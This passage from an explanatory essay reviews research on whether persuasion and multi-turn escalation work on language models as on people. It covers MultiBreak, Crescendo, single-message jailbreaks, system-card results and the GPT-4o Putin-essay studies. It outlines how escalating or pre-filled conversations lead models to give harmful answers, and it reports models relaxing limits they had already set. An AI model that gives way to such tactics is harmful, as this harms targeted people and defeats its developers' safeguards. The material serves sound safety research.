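A bigger problem is that some messages are harmful only in context. Suppose a user gets a chatbot to write ten insults and then asks it to put a classmate's name in front of each. The last message would look like harmless editing on its own. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that some kinds of request look benign in a single message but can be much more effective as attacks when spread over several. Their collection holds 10,389 multi-turn attacks covering 2,665 harmful aims. They built it by keeping the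 attacks that worked and training the attacking model on them, so its success rates don't measure what escalation adds. The collection does show how much a check on only the last message could miss.

In an appendix, Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest a better version, which checks the request both with and without its history and refuses if it looks harmful either way. That would catch the classmate example. It would also refuse some innocent messages that look bad out of context, such as "How do I kill it?" from someone whose computer program has frozen. A developer would have to measure how often that happens before relying on the check.

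### Multi-turn tests of the newest models

Developers now publish results from multi-turn tests in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, covers one model in two configurations. In its multi-turn tests, another Claude model plays a user with a persona, a goal and a set of tactics written by Anthropic's policy experts. The score is the share of conversations that the tested model handles appropriately throughout.

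Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), the model scored 84% on multi-turn tests of child safety and 60% on those of suicide and self-harm. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's website, it scored 100% and 94%. On single messages about the same subjects, it gave a harmless answer more than 99% of the time even without a system prompt. The single-turn and multi-turn tests use different requests and grading, so the gap between 99% and 84% may not be the effect of a gradual approach.

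The most relevant finding is qualitative. Reviewers saw the model sometimes relax "a line it had already drawn", and found it somewhat more receptive than Claude Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate. They said these patterns were not pervasive. Anthropic has since released a successor, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which attackers read the model's replies and change their strategy over several messages. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training.

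Neither system card isolates the effect of persuasion. The simulated users and automated attackers combine whatever tactics seem useful, and neither card compares these conversations with matched ones that leave out a single tactic. *Proprietary Problems*, from the networking and security company Cisco, has the same limitation. It reports attack success rates of 2.19% in a single turn and 11.16% over several turns for Claude Opus 4.5, and 2.74% and 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Those gaps are large, but a longer conversation gives an attacker more chances to succeed and to change tactics, whether or not it begins with a small request.

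## Do models give way for the same reasons as people?

The Wharton experiments show that tactics that work on people can also raise a model's compliance rate. This doesn't establish that the same conditions strengthen or weaken a tactic in both, or that the same process, such as a wish to be consistent, is at work. Different processes can produce the same behaviour. The claim about conditions can be tested separately. For example, paying people for the first small favour can remove the foot-in-the-door effect, so if the claim is right, something comparable should weaken the effect in a model.

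### Two explanations

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it resembles human social responses without implying human experience. They don't know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they think the most likely explanation is how developers train them. Models learn from vast amounts of human writing in which people defer to experts, return favours and stick to what they have agreed to, so they learn what usually follows such cues. Developers then train them further on ratings from people who favour answers that seem polite and cooperative. This may also teach the models to give in to social pressure as people do.

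Meincke and colleagues say that models lack subjective experience and understanding, so they aren't claiming that a model feels bound by its earlier answer. They do infer that the susceptibility lies deeper than explicit reasoning, because persuasion still worked on models that reasoned before answering. But all three models in the 2026 experiment had reasoning switched on, so the experiment can't show what difference reasoning made.

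The rival explanation, which needs no social pattern, is that models tend to continue the kind of text they are given. A model chooses each word based on the text before it, so a full answer to one chemistry question tends to make another full answer more likely. Researchers call this a context effect, after the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time.

These explanations overlap, because anything a user says to a model affects it through the context, and the model's earlier agreement normally exists only as text in the conversation history. They differ on which features of that text matter. If only its subject and tone matter, the same words should have the same effect whoever wrote them. If the model has learned something like commitment, it should also matter whether the earlier answer appears as the model's own and whether it was given freely.

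The Wharton commitment test can't settle this question, because its persuasive version added related material and a full answer as well as the prior agreement. Both explanations predict the rise in compliance it found.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

The closest direct test concerns opinions rather than forbidden requests. People who write an essay against their own view often move towards the position they argued for, especially if they believe they chose to write it. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's beliefs. Someone whose boss ordered the essay has an outside reason for writing it, and usually changes their mind little or not at all.

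Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this procedure on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay of about 600 words for or against Vladimir Putin or, as a control, about the normal distribution. The researchers then announced an unrelated task and asked it to rate Putin's leadership, impact on Russia, economic policies and vision, each on a seven-point scale. They told it to answer from its broad knowledge, not from the essay.

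In a first study of 150 conversations, the ratings moved strongly in the direction of the essay. Lehr and colleagues acknowledged that a context effect could explain this, since a page of praise might lead to more praise. They ran a second study of 900 conversations. In half, they told the model that it could freely choose which side to argue, but that they needed one side more. In the other half, they ordered it to write a particular essay. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations, with higher numbers more favourable to Putin.

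| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Offering the model a choice widened the gap by about a third, adding roughly 0.3 standard deviations in each direction relative to the matching control essays. This is the best evidence for a humanlike effect, because the wording of the request should not affect a model that merely continued in the essay's tone. Lehr and colleagues also considered whether the model wrote more persuasive essays when it had a choice. They had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays, and adjusting for its ratings barely changed the result. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), they found the same pattern with essays about the presidents of China and Egypt.

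But about three quarters of the gap appeared even when the model was told which side to take. Lehr and colleagues note that this is unusual in human studies and may reflect a separate context effect. They also call the effects enormous by human standards, but effects measured in standard deviations look larger in a model because its repeated runs vary less than people do. Harvard reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher on the original scale after choosing to praise him than after choosing to criticise him.

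### The dispute over the essays

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025), Cummins, Elson and Hussey object that every effect in a language model works through its context window. They point out that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly alter what a model writes, which nobody takes as a sign of a self. They think Lehr and colleagues would need to show that the choice effect differs from other effects of prompt wording.

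Their experiment tested whether the model had to write the essay itself for its ratings to shift. They repeated the first Putin study in three ways, sometimes letting the model write the essay and sometimes supplying it in the user's message. The ratings moved towards the essay's position in every version. Dissonance can't easily explain a shift caused by someone else's essay, so this is good evidence that GPT-4o could move towards a position without having argued for it.

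The critique by Cummins and colleagues is weaker evidence about choice, because they didn't repeat the second study and Lehr and colleagues had already granted that context could explain the first. The shifts found in every version may also have differed in size, so a model's own essay might still have an extra effect. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues say that new data invalidate the critique's evidence. They also deny treating the model as human, pointing out that they had described its behaviour as mimicry and said the results did not indicate sentience.

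The larger problem is that the original prompts differed in tone, pressure and explanation as well as in choice. The choice version was a polite request, which explained that the researchers were short of essays on one side. The other version used the phrases "you must" and "I insist". GPT-4o may have treated an essay written under pressure as just an exercise, or given less weight to what a pushy user wanted. A cleaner test would use equally polite wording and the same reason in both versions, and change only whether the model could decline.

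The model's training data may also include descriptions of experiments like this one. Lehr and colleagues based their choice instruction on a standard one from dissonance research, and published studies describe the expected result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tests models on several classic psychological effects and describes cases where an effect appears only when the prompt names the experiment. The Putin prompts didn't name their experiment, but a model might still recognise a familiar set-up.

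Lehr and colleagues argue that if choice still matters once the wording is matched, this would point to something that functions like a human sense of self, because a choice has to belong to someone. A simpler possibility is that a model trained to predict human writing learns that an essay is better evidence of its writer's opinions if the writer chose to write it than if they were ordered to. The model could then answer the later questions as that writer would. It would need some representation of the writer, but not a view of itself.

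This brings the model closer to self-perception theory, in which people judge their own attitudes as an onlooker would. A language model could make the same inference from the text alone. So a cleaner version of the choice result would support the claim that the same conditions matter for models and people, and perhaps that the inference involved is loosely similar. It would not be evidence that models feel discomfort or have a drive to be consistent.

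### Does it matter whose answer it was?

Someone who overhears another person agree to a favour has made no commitment. Researchers can test whether models also respond differently to having given an earlier answer than to having only seen it, by changing who seems to have given that answer.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models changed their answers to questions less often when they could see their earlier answer than when it was hidden. This tendency to stick to the earlier answer disappeared when the researchers told the model that the answer had come from a different model of similar size. The model then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it could see it and 31.3% when it couldn't, which is not a significant difference.

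This is hard to explain if only the subject and tone of the earlier text matter. It also counts against Cummins and colleagues' suggestion that models don't meaningfully distinguish their own text from other people's. But sticking to an answer is quite different from granting a larger request, and we don't yet know whether the same label would affect a jailbreak.

Evidence from jailbreaks mostly suggests that models give way for different reasons than people do. Weng and colleagues took conversations in which their escalating attack had worked on a small Llama 3.1 model and gave the histories to other models, which had never agreed to any of the earlier requests themselves. The attack still succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 74% on Qwen2 and 76% on Mistral, compared with 95% or 96% when they attacked these models directly.

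Commitment could still explain this result, because a model has no separate memory of what it agreed to and may treat earlier answers as its own if a borrowed history presents them that way. The experiment shows that the target doesn't need to have produced the answers, but whose answers they appear to be may still matter. The loss of 20 to 25 points isn't clear evidence either way, because a borrowed history can't adapt to the target's refusals as a direct attack does.

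Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, removed the back-and-forth by combining the requests in each of 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks into a single message. They tested three layouts on four models and compared each of the 12 combinations with the original conversations. The success rate rose in six of the 12, and the changes ranged from a fall of 7.8 percentage points to a rise of 14.3. Their headline gain of 17.5 points comes from taking the best of the three layouts for each request, which gives the single-message version three chances to succeed.

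So an attacker often doesn't need the model to agree to one request before making the next. However, these figures count moderately harmful answers as successes. Answers with the highest possible harm score became rarer in ten of the 12 comparisons, and for GPT-4o mini they fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%. Separate turns may help an attacker get the most harmful answers, even if they aren't needed for a partial success. Commitment may also still play a role in the single message, because the model answers the requests in order and has already answered the others when it reaches the last one.

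### Evidence from inside the model

As a model reads text, it produces patterns of numbers called internal representations, which researchers can examine for signs of what changes as a conversation escalates. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* for Crescendo, the attack that builds on the target's own replies. They studied a small Llama 3 model and a version with extra training against jailbreaks.

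The researchers first trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to tell from the internal representations whether an answer came from a set of harmful examples or a set of harmless ones. On new single-turn examples, the probes were right more than 99% of the time. The researchers then took five successful Crescendo conversations and fed each model the same final answer with varying amounts of the preceding history. As they included more of the history, the probes generally classified less of the answer as harmful, and most of the drop usually came with the first added exchange.

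When the researchers replaced the history with a blunt statement of the harmful request, the probes classified much more of the same answer as harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that each step looks harmless enough in context that the model never starts treating the conversation as one it should refuse. That would also explain why the extra training had cut the success rate of various single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%, while 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded.

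Two further tests bear on commitment. In one, the researchers put the whole history into a single user message, which removed the markers showing that the model had written the earlier replies. The probe results were almost identical, and the attack generally still worked. In the other, they kept the earlier replies but prevented them from influencing the final answer. The probes then classified more of the answer as harmful in some conversations, but in others the change made much less difference, and the user's messages seemed to account for most of the attack's effect.

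These results favour the context account. The content of the earlier replies sometimes mattered, but labelling them as the model's own hardly did. However, the results come from only five conversations and two closely related models with 8 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that because the probes were trained on single-turn examples, they may partly have detected that a conversation was long or unusual rather than that it seemed harmless. Removing the markers also doesn't necessarily hide who wrote what, because a series of questions and answers still looks like a chat with an assistant.

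Newer models may not behave the same way. In the Wharton reciprocity prompts, the user, rather than the model, supplied the earlier instructions, and compliance was far lower than in the commitment test. However, the prompts also differed in other ways.

### Resistance, surveys and forbidden requests

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models comply much less when they detect a persuasion tactic. People show similar resistance, called reactance, when they feel pushed. The parahuman account predicts this kind of similarity, but safety training would also produce it if developers trained models to treat flattery or false urgency as signs of a jailbreak. The two explanations differ on harmless requests. Reactance should make a model less willing to help a flatterer with a poem, while training against jailbreaks should mainly affect requests the model might refuse anyway.

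According to the same interview, telling a model that a survey of people favoured doing something made it more likely to do it, while a survey of AIs had no effect. People tend to follow others they see as similar to themselves. If a model had the same tendency and regarded itself as an AI, the survey of AIs should have influenced it at least as much as the survey of people. The result makes more sense if the model learned from human writing that people's opinions carry weight. The remark therefore supports the parahuman account of where the behaviour comes from, but counts against the idea that models follow their own peers as people do.

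Meincke and Shapiro gave no figures for either observation in the interview, so both still need testing. The 2025 insult experiment and its claim about other models can't settle the question, because compliance with the control prompt was already too high to rise much.

People and models may also differ in the kinds of requests for which the effect occurs. Human foot-in-the-door experiments have mostly asked for help with good causes, and it is unclear whether the effect extends much further. Models show it for requests involving insults and regulated drugs. This might mean that a different process is at work, or only that psychologists have rarely tried to lead people step by step into bad behaviour. A model's willingness to call someone "silly" may also not be much like a person's first misdeed, since for the model it could just be evidence that insults are allowed in the conversation.

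### How to separate the explanations

A better experiment would keep the earlier words the same and vary only who appears to have said them and whether they were said freely. In each conversation below, for example, the same short reply containing the word "silly" appears before the user asks the chatbot to call him a jerk.

| Earlier part of the conversation | If only the text matters | If something like commitment matters |
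|---|---|---|
| The user pastes in another chatbot's reply | Compliance rises | Compliance rises little |
| The model gives the reply, and was free to decline | It rises by the same amount | It rises most |
| The model gives the reply, and was required to | It rises by the same amount | It rises less than with a free choice |

The researchers would compare all three with the bare request and with a conversation of the same length about something else. The instructions about choice would have to be equally polite, and the pasted reply would have to be clearly labeled so the model couldn't take it for its own. They could also add a conversation in which the model agrees to say "silly" but the user changes the subject before it does. In the 1966 soap experiment, a promise like that had little effect on people. The experiment would need many different requests and wordings, each run a few times,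 rather than a handful of prompts run hundreds of times.

If compliance matched the last column, the effect would depend on some of the same conditions in models as in people. To learn about the process, researchers would also have to intervene inside the model. They could look for a representation that distinguishes the model's own replies from quoted ones, then alter it without changing the text. If compliance fell, that would indicate that the model had been using the fact that the reply was its own.

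Researchers could separately test the parahuman account's claim about training by comparing two versions of an open model, one trained only to continue text and one also trained on human ratings. The first version rarely refuses anything, so compliance would be a poor measure, but opinion ratings like those in the Putin study would work for both. If the effect of choice appeared only in the second version, training on human writing would not be enough to explain it.
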